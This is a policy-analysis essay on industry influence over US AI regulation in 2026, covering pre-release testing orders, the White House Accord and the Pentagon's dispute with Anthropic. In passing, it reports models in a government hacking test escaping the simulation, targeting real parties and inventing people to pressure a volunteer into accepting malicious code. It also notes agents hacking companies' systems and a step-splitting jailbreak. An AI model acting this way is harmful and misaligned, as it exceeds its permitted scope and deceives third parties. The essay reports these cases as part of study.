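The labs reply that their proposals exempt small companies. OpenAI says that federal rules should reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". Anthropic's thresholds would exempt nearly every start-up. Khan accepts that narrow rules are easier on small firms but points out that a growing company would still face a "tollbooth" when it reached the frontier. How much that matters depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays for the tests.

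The history of the state laws mostly counts against the critics' theory that large labs want strict rules to burden their rivals. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic was the only major lab to support SB 53 publicly. Changes made in response to the industry's objections raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which freed medium-sized competitors from the law's main duties. New York's switch from training costs to revenue also helped newcomers, since a start-up can spend billions on a powerful model before it has any revenue.

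A rule can still help large companies that never asked for it. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that in the first week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, websites shared data with 15% fewer outside technology firms, and the market for those firms' services became 17% more concentrated. Smaller firms lost the most market share, while Google, which hadn't campaigned for the law, gained. The number of firms that websites used returned to its earlier level by the end of the year.

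Safety laws for frontier models could have a similar effect, and examining a company's motives wouldn't reveal it. Researchers could instead check whether developers avoid growing past $500 million in revenue, or sell themselves to a larger lab just before reaching it.

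## What officials know only through the companies

An official who drafts rules without company help, accepts no industry money and wants no industry job can still know AI mainly through the labs. The labs built the models, ran most of the tests and pay many of the people the official might ask for a second opinion. Dickinson points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, and that the large technology companies supplying this expertise have their own interests.

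This kind of influence doesn't require anyone to do a favour. Suppose the builder who is rewiring the couple's house tells their inspector which faults to worry about, lends the inspector a meter that detects only those faults, and recommends an electrician to confirm the readings. Even if all three are honest, the couple will hear only about faults that the builder thought worth measuring.

### Who holds the results

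A lab knows about every test it ran, including those it didn't publish. Suppose a new model passes 17 of a lab's 20 safety tests, and the lab publishes a report on 10 of the passes. Nothing in the report is false, but an official who reads it sees a perfect record even though the model failed 15% of the tests.

In theory, sceptical officials could prevent this if they knew that a company had more to disclose. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) considers a seller who can hide facts but can't lie about them. If buyers know the seller has something to reveal and treat silence as bad news, the seller does best to reveal everything. But an official who has never heard of the other 10 tests can't treat their absence as a warning.

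Experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed gave examples of such silence. OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and several companies wouldn't say what was in their training data. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) adds the case of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Companies also have ordinary commercial and security reasons for keeping such things private, so silence alone doesn't show that they meant to mislead anyone.

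Pre-release review narrows the gap in officials' knowledge only at the end of a model's development. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. By then, a lab may already have been using the model internally, and officials would know only what the lab had told them about that use.

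### Who defines the risks and designs the tests

Companies also help decide what officials look for. One British policy expert told Wei and colleagues that companies hold workshops that frame for policymakers which harms matter most. An AI ethics researcher thought police and military uses had gone unnoticed because of all the attention to chatbots and image generators. According to a former congressional staffer, companies like to argue about technical details, where they have the data and officials don't. The staffer compared arguing with them to disputing a military strategy using the military's own statistics.

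The design of a test can matter as much as the choice of risk. A model might refuse a direct request for a dangerous chemical recipe but supply the same recipe if the request is split into ten innocent-looking steps. It would pass a test of direct requests and fail one that allowed longer conversations. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) meant to measure how harmless a model is mostly measure how capable it is. A lab could therefore report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model.

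In October 2026 Scale AI published a benchmark for chemistry risks through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The benchmark is meant to help government agencies judge how risky a model is. Meta owns a stake in Scale, so a company with ties to one lab has written a test that agencies could apply to all labs. There is no evidence that the test favours Meta, and Scale knows more about writing such tests than most agencies do.

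The government can also write its own tests. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that CAISI's parent institute launched a platform in July that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. A lab can't train its model to pass a test it hasn't seen. That advantage would shrink if CAISI developed its tests jointly with the labs, as OpenAI has proposed.

### Who pays the outside experts

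Officials who distrust the labs can consult professors, but many professors also have ties to the industry. Casper and colleagues cite Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, who found that a large majority of the computer science faculty they examined had at some point taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. Birhane and colleagues describe company-sponsored doctorates, joint grants and dual appointments that let academics draw a company salary while publishing under a university's name. Universities also lack the computing power to study the largest models, so researchers often need a company's help.

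Funding can tilt the advice officials get without changing anyone's mind. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people who already agree with them. Suppose 100 professors each write one paper a year and are evenly split over a proposed rule. If companies fund 30 of the 50 opponents, and the money allows each of the 30 to write a second paper, officials will see 80 papers against the rule and 50 for it.

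Nobody has measured how much industry money changes findings about AI. The best evidence comes from medicine, where *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined many comparisons of drug and device studies and found that manufacturer-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked. Standard checks of the studies' quality didn't explain the difference, so the cause may be which questions the sponsors asked.

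Industry funding doesn't always prevent criticism, however. Birhane and colleagues published their paper, which calls the industry's influence an emergency, at FAccT, a conference they list among those that big technology companies sponsor. Their research group gets its money from foundations, which also have views on AI and can choose to support people who share them.

### What 17 interviews can show

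Wei and colleagues tried to find out which channels of influence matter most in American AI policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, and counted how many of them identified each channel as important:

| Channel | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Academic capture, meaning influence over universities and think tanks | 10 |
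| Information management, meaning control over what officials learn | 9 |
| Status, which makes officials defer to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Flooding officials with information | 1 |

The researchers found their experts through lists of AI policy specialists, web searches and referrals. Two had worked in Congress, five were academics or other researchers, and ten came from think tanks, foundations and advocacy groups, four of them European. The researchers looked for a range of political views but did not invite anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. A lobbyist for one of these companies might have explained which methods work, or disputed the experts' whole account.

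The sample wasn't random, so 15 out of 17 doesn't mean that 88% of experts agree. The interviewer also showed everyone a table of possible channels, which probably prompted some answers. The counts measure how many people thought a channel was important, not how much it changed policy. If 15 experts think agenda-setting nudges the debate and four think donations decide it, donations could still be the stronger influence. The interviews took place more than a year before the AI super PACs existed.

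Most interviewees didn't think the industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about its influence. They mostly feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to gain an advantage over competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening.

### What 100 news articles can show

Birhane and colleagues used their list of 27 mechanisms to identify 249 examples of corporate influence in 100 news articles. Of these articles, 25 came from a collection the researchers had shared among themselves. The other 75 were Reuters stories they selected from 24,629 search results covering the AI Act negotiations and three summits.

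Two researchers read each article separately and labelled the mechanisms they saw. They chose exactly the same labels for 21 articles, shared at least one label on another 44, and shared none on the remaining 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. This left the 249 instances, but because the researchers disagreed so much at first, another team could easily have reached a different total.

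The choice of articles mattered even more. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own collection but in only 3% of the Reuters stories, or about two of the 75. Lobbyists surely did more than that during three summits and the negotiation of a major law. But reporters seldom hear about a private dinner with a legislator's aide, while they can easily cover a chief executive telling a summit that regulation stifles innovation. A count based on news coverage will therefore overrepresent speeches relative to private meetings.

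Many of the 249 instances concern companies that allegedly broke copyright, privacy or competition law, which can happen without any influence over an official, so 249 isn't a count of captured policies. Birhane and colleagues say they didn't try to measure how much capture there is or what causes it. Their call to treat it as an emergency therefore rests on more than their data.

Both studies suggest that much of the companies' influence comes through ideas and information. Agenda-setting ranked first in the interviews, and attempts to shape knowledge or public debate appeared in 55 of the 100 articles. This agreement is weaker evidence because Birhane and colleagues drew on earlier research, including the interview study, for their list. The studies differ sharply on lobbying, which came up in 13 of 17 interviews but only two of 75 Reuters stories. The interviews are more believable on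 this point because experts on Washington see things that reporters can't. Neither study compared what officials decided with what they would have decided without the companies.

### Who brings evidence to regulators

Federal agencies often ask the public for comments before they write rules or guidance. If companies controlled what officials learn from these comments, company comments should contain more evidence than other people's. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), using 40 requests for comment about AI from 10 agencies. They started with 13,698 comments, dropped short ones and mass mailings, and used language models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

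Businesses cited fewer sources than any other group except individuals. The study's estimates imply these numbers for a comment of typical length:

| Who commented | Sources cited |
|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 |
| Businesses | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 2.5 |

The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did, so some companies may leave the detailed arguments to their associations.

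Many organisations cited their own work. Of the 779 commenters, 38 produced 55% of all the self-citations, and these 38 included 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the papers had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

So officials who ask for comments get plenty of evidence from outside the industry. This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, which only one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had raised. But "business" here includes every kind of company, of which the labs are a small part. A count of citations also misses what labs know but nobody has published, such as details of unreleased models that outside academics may know nothing about.

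Supplying evidence doesn't guarantee influence either. Tran and colleagues couldn't measure the effect of the comments, but they cite earlier research by Susan Webb Yackee and others in which businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they mentioned a comment. Officials also don't always ask for input. In August, when they presented the framework for testing frontier models, only a handful of companies were in the room, according to Nolan's source.

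### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

In 2024, 17 researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the evidence for AI risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Governor Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing California's SB 1047.

Casper and colleagues replied that a high standard of proof can prevent governments from getting the evidence they need. If officials wait for proof and only the labs can produce it, a lab can delay a rule by not looking for the danger or by not reporting it. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation by calling for more research.

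Casper and colleagues add that a good record can mislead when accidents are rare but severe. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on its tenth mission, after nine successful ones. Those nine flights were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe, because even if each launch had carried a 10% risk of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would have been 0.9⁹, or about 39%.

The case for waiting is that a rule based on guesses may target the wrong danger and be hard to repeal. The 17 researchers also wanted more evaluation of models and reporting of incidents, both of which would produce evidence. The two sides mainly disagree about whether governments should compel companies to provide that evidence now. Casper and colleagues would start by requiring companies to document and report risks. Such rules commit a government to much less than a limit on what companies may build.

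They also found that five of the 17 had company ties that the article didn't disclose. One was a vice-president at Meta, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies such as World Labs, Databricks and Together.ai. A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it didn't name them. Readers should have been told about these ties because the companies could gain or lose from the policies the article discussed.

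The omission doesn't make the argument wrong, and the ties don't reliably predict what the five would recommend. Fei-Fei Li, who co-founded World Labs, later helped lead the expert group whose report prompted the yearly audits in the July 2025 draft of SB 53, which the industry opposed.

### What government testers can find out for themselves

Governments that can test models themselves don't have to rely on the labs' word. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) set seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks and described the results in its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026. In 10 of 122 runs, a model went outside the simulation and targeted real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions in late July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project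 and invented people to press a volunteer into accepting it. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

Most of the 19 actions came from one model's sustained effort to solve a single task, so the numbers don't show that Mythos 5 is eight times as dangerous as its rival. The institute had also given the models internet access, switched off the companies' safety filters and, in some runs, worded the task so that it seemed impossible to solve within the rules. It disclosed all of this, as well as its own failure to watch the models closely enough.

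It is less clear how unwelcome the findings were. Few businesses would want to buy a model that invents people to deceive a stranger, though the law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show how powerful the models were. On the same day, a second testing organisation reported more cases involving the two labs' models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

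The institute still depended on the companies for access. It could switch off the filters only because it was a "trusted testing partner", a status that a company could withdraw after an embarrassing report. Neither company is known to have done so, and the institute said it was still investigating the incident with both.

CAISI has also found some things out for itself. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had discovered two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The same month, CAISI published a critical evaluation of the Chinese lab DeepSeek's models, which CAISI could download and run without the company's permission. It can't do that with the leading American models because their owners keep the weights private.

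What government testers can learn therefore depends on the question:

| Question | Can CAISI or AISI answer it with their own staff? |
|---|---|
| What can a downloadable model do? | Yes, without the developer's help |
| What can a leading private model do just before release? | Yes, if the lab gives access and there is enough time |
| What would it do without its safety filters? | Only if the lab agrees to switch them off |
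| How does the lab use its unreleased models internally? | No, unless the lab tells them |
| Which tests did the lab run and leave unpublished? | No, unless the lab tells them |
| How will the model affect jobs or fraud after release? | Hardly, because laboratory tests predict such effects poorly |

Money limits even the tests that CAISI could run alone. If each tester costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, its $10 million budget would employ 40 people and leave nothing for computing. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate budget law. A bigger budget would pay for more testers and computing, but CAISI would still need a lab's consent, or a law that compels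 disclosure, to see the lab's unpublished results or its internal use of new models.

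## One decision followed from draft to outcome: the 2026 rules on testing models before release

In 2026 the White House wrote rules for giving government testers access to new models. The rules changed several times between May and September, and reporters learned a lot about who intervened and when. That makes it possible to check, at each step, whether companies changed the policy or got something officials already preferred.

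### Why the White House took up testing

The Trump administration spent its first year removing AI safety measures. It changed course because of Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had led the company to restrict access to the government and a small group of technology and financial companies. According to Kahn, the White House then stopped Anthropic from adding more companies. In effect, the government was already licensing one model without written rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 turned out to be almost as capable, but the government paid less attention to who could use it.

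Officials considered several ways to replace these improvised decisions. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* relays a New York Times report that the options included a formal review of new models and a weaker system, in which the government would see models first but couldn't block them. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested requiring approval before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, replied on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". The White House therefore seems to have rejected compulsory approval before any executive phoned Trump about the order.

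Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their early plans. People at leading AI companies told Axios anonymously that the labs saw a need to work with the government to avoid harsher measures. So a lab may have supported voluntary review only because it preferred this to the alternatives.

### The signing that Trump cancelled

The draft that reached Trump in May would have let labs submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Officials from several departments had negotiated the wording for weeks, and Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support. Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May with technology executives around him, but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand.

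Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. Semafor reports that they succeeded because they could appeal to sympathetic officials in Vice President Vance's office and at the National Economic Council. If so, some of Hassett's own staff at the council opposed even a voluntary review soon after he suggested a mandatory one.

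Only Sacks's argument is known in any detail. Kahn, citing Politico, reports that Sacks feared the voluntary review would work as a licence in practice and slow new releases. He also worried that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Earlier that week he had reportedly said he wouldn't oppose the order.

All these accounts of the calls rest on unnamed sources. Several news organisations name the same three callers, so the calls probably took place, although the reporters may have spoken to the same people. It is less certain that the calls decided the matter. One of Axios' sources dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted", which suggests the source had taken a side. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reports, from some of its own unnamed sources, that the signing was postponed because several chief executives couldn't attend.

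Trump gave the only explanation on the record. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

### What he signed twelve days later

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in private on 2 June. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* confirms that the government review period fell from 90 days in the unsigned draft to 30 in the signed order.

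In the White House text, the 30 days come before the model goes to "other trusted partners", although many news reports describe them as 30 days before public release. The lab and the government choose these partner organisations together and give them early access to the model so they can strengthen their defences.

If a lab gives a model to banks and power companies 60 days before releasing it to the public, the government could first see the model 90 days before the public does, as early as under the May draft. If the lab instead releases the model to everyone at once, the government gets at most 30 days' notice. The change therefore shortens the government's warning by zero to 60 days, depending on how labs release their models. Thirty days is a maximum, so a lab that offered one day of access would still comply with the order.

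Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This seems to respond to Sacks's complaint, but it may have changed little, because Semafor reported that the May draft wouldn't have created an official licensing system either. The clause also protects the labs less than it seems to, because Congress could still pass a licensing law, a later president could replace the order, and officials could restrict a model under other powers, as the Commerce Department did in June with export controls on Anthropic's models.

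The order also settled a dispute between agencies. The Commerce Department had wanted to keep leading the testing through CAISI, and the intelligence agencies had wanted to take over. Trump gave the director of the NSA the authority to decide which models the review covers. The NSA and the other agencies in charge only have to consult the Commerce Department, and the order doesn't mention CAISI. The Treasury leads a new clearinghouse for software flaws, even though a person in the technology industry had questioned the Treasury's expertise when talking to Axios about the May draft.

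### The unpublished framework

The order told officials to design the details of the review "with AI developers" within 60 days. In early July, officials and developers were discussing benchmarks, timelines and who could have access to advanced models, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported that at the end of July it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model and whether the review was really voluntary.

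OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft before the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Neither the draft nor their comments are public, so outsiders can't tell whether the comments corrected technical mistakes or led to the removal of something important. In California, outsiders could compare Anthropic's requests with the final law because the company's letters were published.

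On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time but wouldn't disclose its contents. Trump's order had classified the process for measuring hacking abilities, but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Officials went through the text with companies the next day. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, cites a report that the White House generally left smaller and open-source developers out of such conversations. Both accounts could be right if the White House invited only a few smaller developers.

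What outsiders know about the contents comes from people briefed on those meetings, whom Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* doesn't name. According to them:

- The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models, which anyone can download, and says that nothing in it restricts them after release.
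- During a 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, few employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does.
- Various administration officials carry out the review, not a single agency.

Excluding open models is hard to defend on safety grounds. A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a check before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. Officials can test an open model themselves after release, but by then hackers can use it too.

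The exclusion also counts against the idea that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote the framework to suit themselves. They mostly sell closed models, so the framework covers them but not their competitors' open models. Nvidia and Meta, which have both released open models, had more reason to want the exclusion. But the administration may not have needed persuading, because it had already promised to encourage open models in its 2025 AI Action Plan.

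Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling". In September, more than 25 groups from the left and right, led by the advocacy groups Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish it. According to Stan, the coalition argued that secrecy strengthens the biggest labs and leaves everyone else uninformed. Secrecy hurts a company close to the frontier because it can't tell whether its next model will need a review. A start-up with weaker models loses less, because the framework probably doesn't apply to it.

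There is no evidence that the labs asked for the secrecy. According to Axios, companies wanted to know early whether the framework would cover the models they were developing, and those outside the meetings couldn't find out.

Officials had begun reviewing models before the framework existed. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google shared a hacking-related model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before its release that month. The framework may therefore have formalized practices that officials and a few labs already followed.

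### The White House Accord

By September the administration was under more pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, and data centres had become a problem for Republicans before the midterms, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. Some chief executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown in AI development.

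On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control it asks of each company:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
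2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on them.

None of these layers involves the government. The companies aren't required to show the auditors' reports to CAISI or the public. In the rewiring example, this would be like the builder hiring an inspector who reports to the builder's own board. This arrangement can still catch faults, because a board has good reasons to avoid a disaster, but the couple who own the house would have to trust the board to tell them about any faults.

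Zuckerberg came up with the accord, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). The idea grew out of a conversation at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, less than two weeks before the signing. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at the dinner. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and sent round a draft, and Huang gathered support among the guests invited to lunch at the White House. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

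The sources were again anonymous, and Meta declined to comment to Politico. But the account is better supported than most, since Semafor had three sources and Politico had five. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but their companies didn't sign.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. It sets no penalties and no timetable, though it says that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start". Zuckerberg used the same words, while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The accord didn't cancel the June order, so the voluntary government review continues alongside it.

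### The versions compared

| Version | Review period | Binding? | Who decides | Who saw the text | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May draft order | Up to 90 days before release | No | National security agencies would test; departments disagreed over who should lead | Officials; leading labs heard what was in it | Mostly unnamed sources |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No; doesn't authorise compulsory licensing | NSA director decides which models it covers | Everyone, after signing | Official text |
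| July draft framework | Up to 30 days, under the order | No | Unknown | Officials, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Press reports; draft unpublished |
| August framework | 30 days | No | Various officials | Officials and invited companies | Unnamed sources, apart from the White House's statement that it was complete |
| White House Accord, 29 September | None | "Morally binding", with no penalties | Each company, its auditor and its board | Executives and some officials; everyone after signing | Published text; unnamed sources on who drafted it |

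No version of the order would have forced a lab to submit a model or let the government block one, so the companies' lobbying of Trump in May can't have turned a compulsory test into a voluntary one. At most, it changed how long the review lasted, when the order came and how firmly the order ruled out licensing. The accord was a larger change in direction, because it put the companies in charge of the checking.

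### Testing the explanations

**Company pressure** explains the timing of the cancellation better than anything else. Trump had a text, a date and a guest list, and he changed his mind within hours of the reported calls. But the calls mattered only if he would otherwise have signed. If p₁ is the chance that he would cancel after such calls and p₀ is the chance without them, the chance that the cancellation depended on the calls is 1 − p₀/p₁, assuming they could only make cancelling more likely.

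Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of cancellation with the calls, p₁, was 50%. If the chance without them, p₀, was only 5%, there is a 90% chance that the calls made the difference. If Trump already had enough doubts that p₀ was 25%, the chance that they made the difference falls to 50%. The planned ceremony suggests a low p₀, and the reports of his distaste for the order suggest a higher one.

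Company pressure doesn't explain why, twelve days later, Trump signed an order that the callers hadn't wanted in May. The companies were also divided. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models had prompted the order, supported the draft and lost, at least for a time, to the heads of two rival labs and an investor. Even the opponents didn't object to all testing, since xAI had agreed weeks before Musk's call to let the Commerce Department test its models. Musk and Zuckerberg may have won the argument with the other labs because they could reach the President personally at the last moment.

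**Trump's own dislike of regulation** explains why he listened and why he liked an accord under which the companies police themselves. One of Axios' sources gave this dislike as the main reason for the delay, saying he "just hates regulation". But his views didn't change between agreeing to the ceremony and cancelling it, so they can't explain the timing on their own. He also accepted a review in June, and his administration restricted Anthropic's models that month more severely than the May draft would have allowed.

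**Fear of falling behind China** is the reason Trump gave in public, and it fits the shorter review, because a lab that waits 90 days to release a model could lose much of its lead. But the review was voluntary, so a lab in a hurry could have declined it. Concern about China can also support testing, because officials who see a powerful hacking tool first can fix American systems before an enemy attacks them. Sacks made the same argument about China as Trump, so Trump may have been repeating what a caller had just told him. If so, fear of China and company pressure are parts of the same explanation.

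**Disagreement inside the government** explains who got which job in the signed order and perhaps why several officials share the reviews. It may also have helped the callers, who found allies among officials who already disliked the draft. It explains the sudden cancellation less well, because the agencies had been arguing for weeks and had still produced a text for Trump to sign. It also doesn't obviously explain the cut to 30 days.

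The scheduling explanation is the weakest. If absent executives had been the only problem, Trump could have signed the same text at a later ceremony, but he signed a different text in private.

Public opinion may explain why the order was revived. In the week of the cancellation, more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including Steve Bannon, urged him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. A poll by the Future of Life Institute found that 79% of Republican voters favoured government safety tests before release. The institute campaigns for such rules, so its figure may be too high, but Trump still had a political reason to sign something. The June text had a shorter review and an explicit statement against licensing, which gave both sides something. *Trump signs scaled back AI executive order* also describes it as a compromise after weeks of internal debate.

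Most likely, the calls delayed the order and helped to shorten the review, but only because Trump and some of his officials already had doubts. The drafts written between 21 May and 2 June could show whether this is right. If officials were already planning before the calls to cut the review to 30 days, the companies would be much less responsible for the change.

The accord is stronger evidence that a company influenced the text than that it changed Trump's mind. A lab's chief executive drafted the accord and the President signed it within days, but he had already resisted new safety rules and the accord created none. Its larger effect may have been to hold off compulsory tests, much as Olney expected of the railroad commission. The accord gave Trump something to announce after the hacking incidents other than compulsory tests, but so far there is no evidence that it stopped a stricter plan.

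### Changes since September

Trump told reporters at the signing that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. On 4 October he instead announced the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. They are Jay Clayton; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael of the Defense Department; and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office and is a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force has no authority from Congress, so it can't compel a lab to hand over a model.

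Ferguson's agency, the FTC, can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by breaking public promises, so a lab that advertised its compliance with the accord and then ignored it might face a case. This could give the "morally binding" text some legal force, but enforcement would depend on an agency whose chairman helps lead the President's AI policy.

In early November, days after Democrats won the midterms, the White House called off a technology panel that included Zuckerberg and Huang (Rowe, 2026, *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*). Five weeks earlier, Trump had seated both men beside him at the lunch where they signed the accord. The panel may only be delayed, and its cancellation did not change the June order or the accord.

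## When the government overrides the companies, and when the companies disagree

In 2026 the Trump administration blacklisted Anthropic from military contracts and, less than four months later, forced the company's two newest models off the market. A government that simply did what AI companies wanted would have done neither. But officials could have been helping some labs by hurting another, and by Carpenter and Moss's test that would also be capture if the favoured labs had worked to bring it about.

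### The Pentagon blacklists Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law predated AI's current capabilities. He offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

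Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, if it didn't agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

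Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the government had never before called an American company. One of the laws the government used defines the term as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The next day Hegseth's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote in an email to Amodei about a new contract draft, "I think we are very close here".

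Because Hegseth had relied on two different laws, Anthropic sued in two courts, and they reached opposite conclusions.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. In a four-page memo, the government's only written justification, Michael wrote that Anthropic's risk level rose partly because it had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but nobody disputed the company's evidence that it can't access a model once the military has installed it. Lin struck down one designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

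A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at a hearing in May, according to Newsday.

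On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing the Pentagon, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Until the court grants the request, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of the contracts that the second law covers.

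### Public control, favouritism or punishment?

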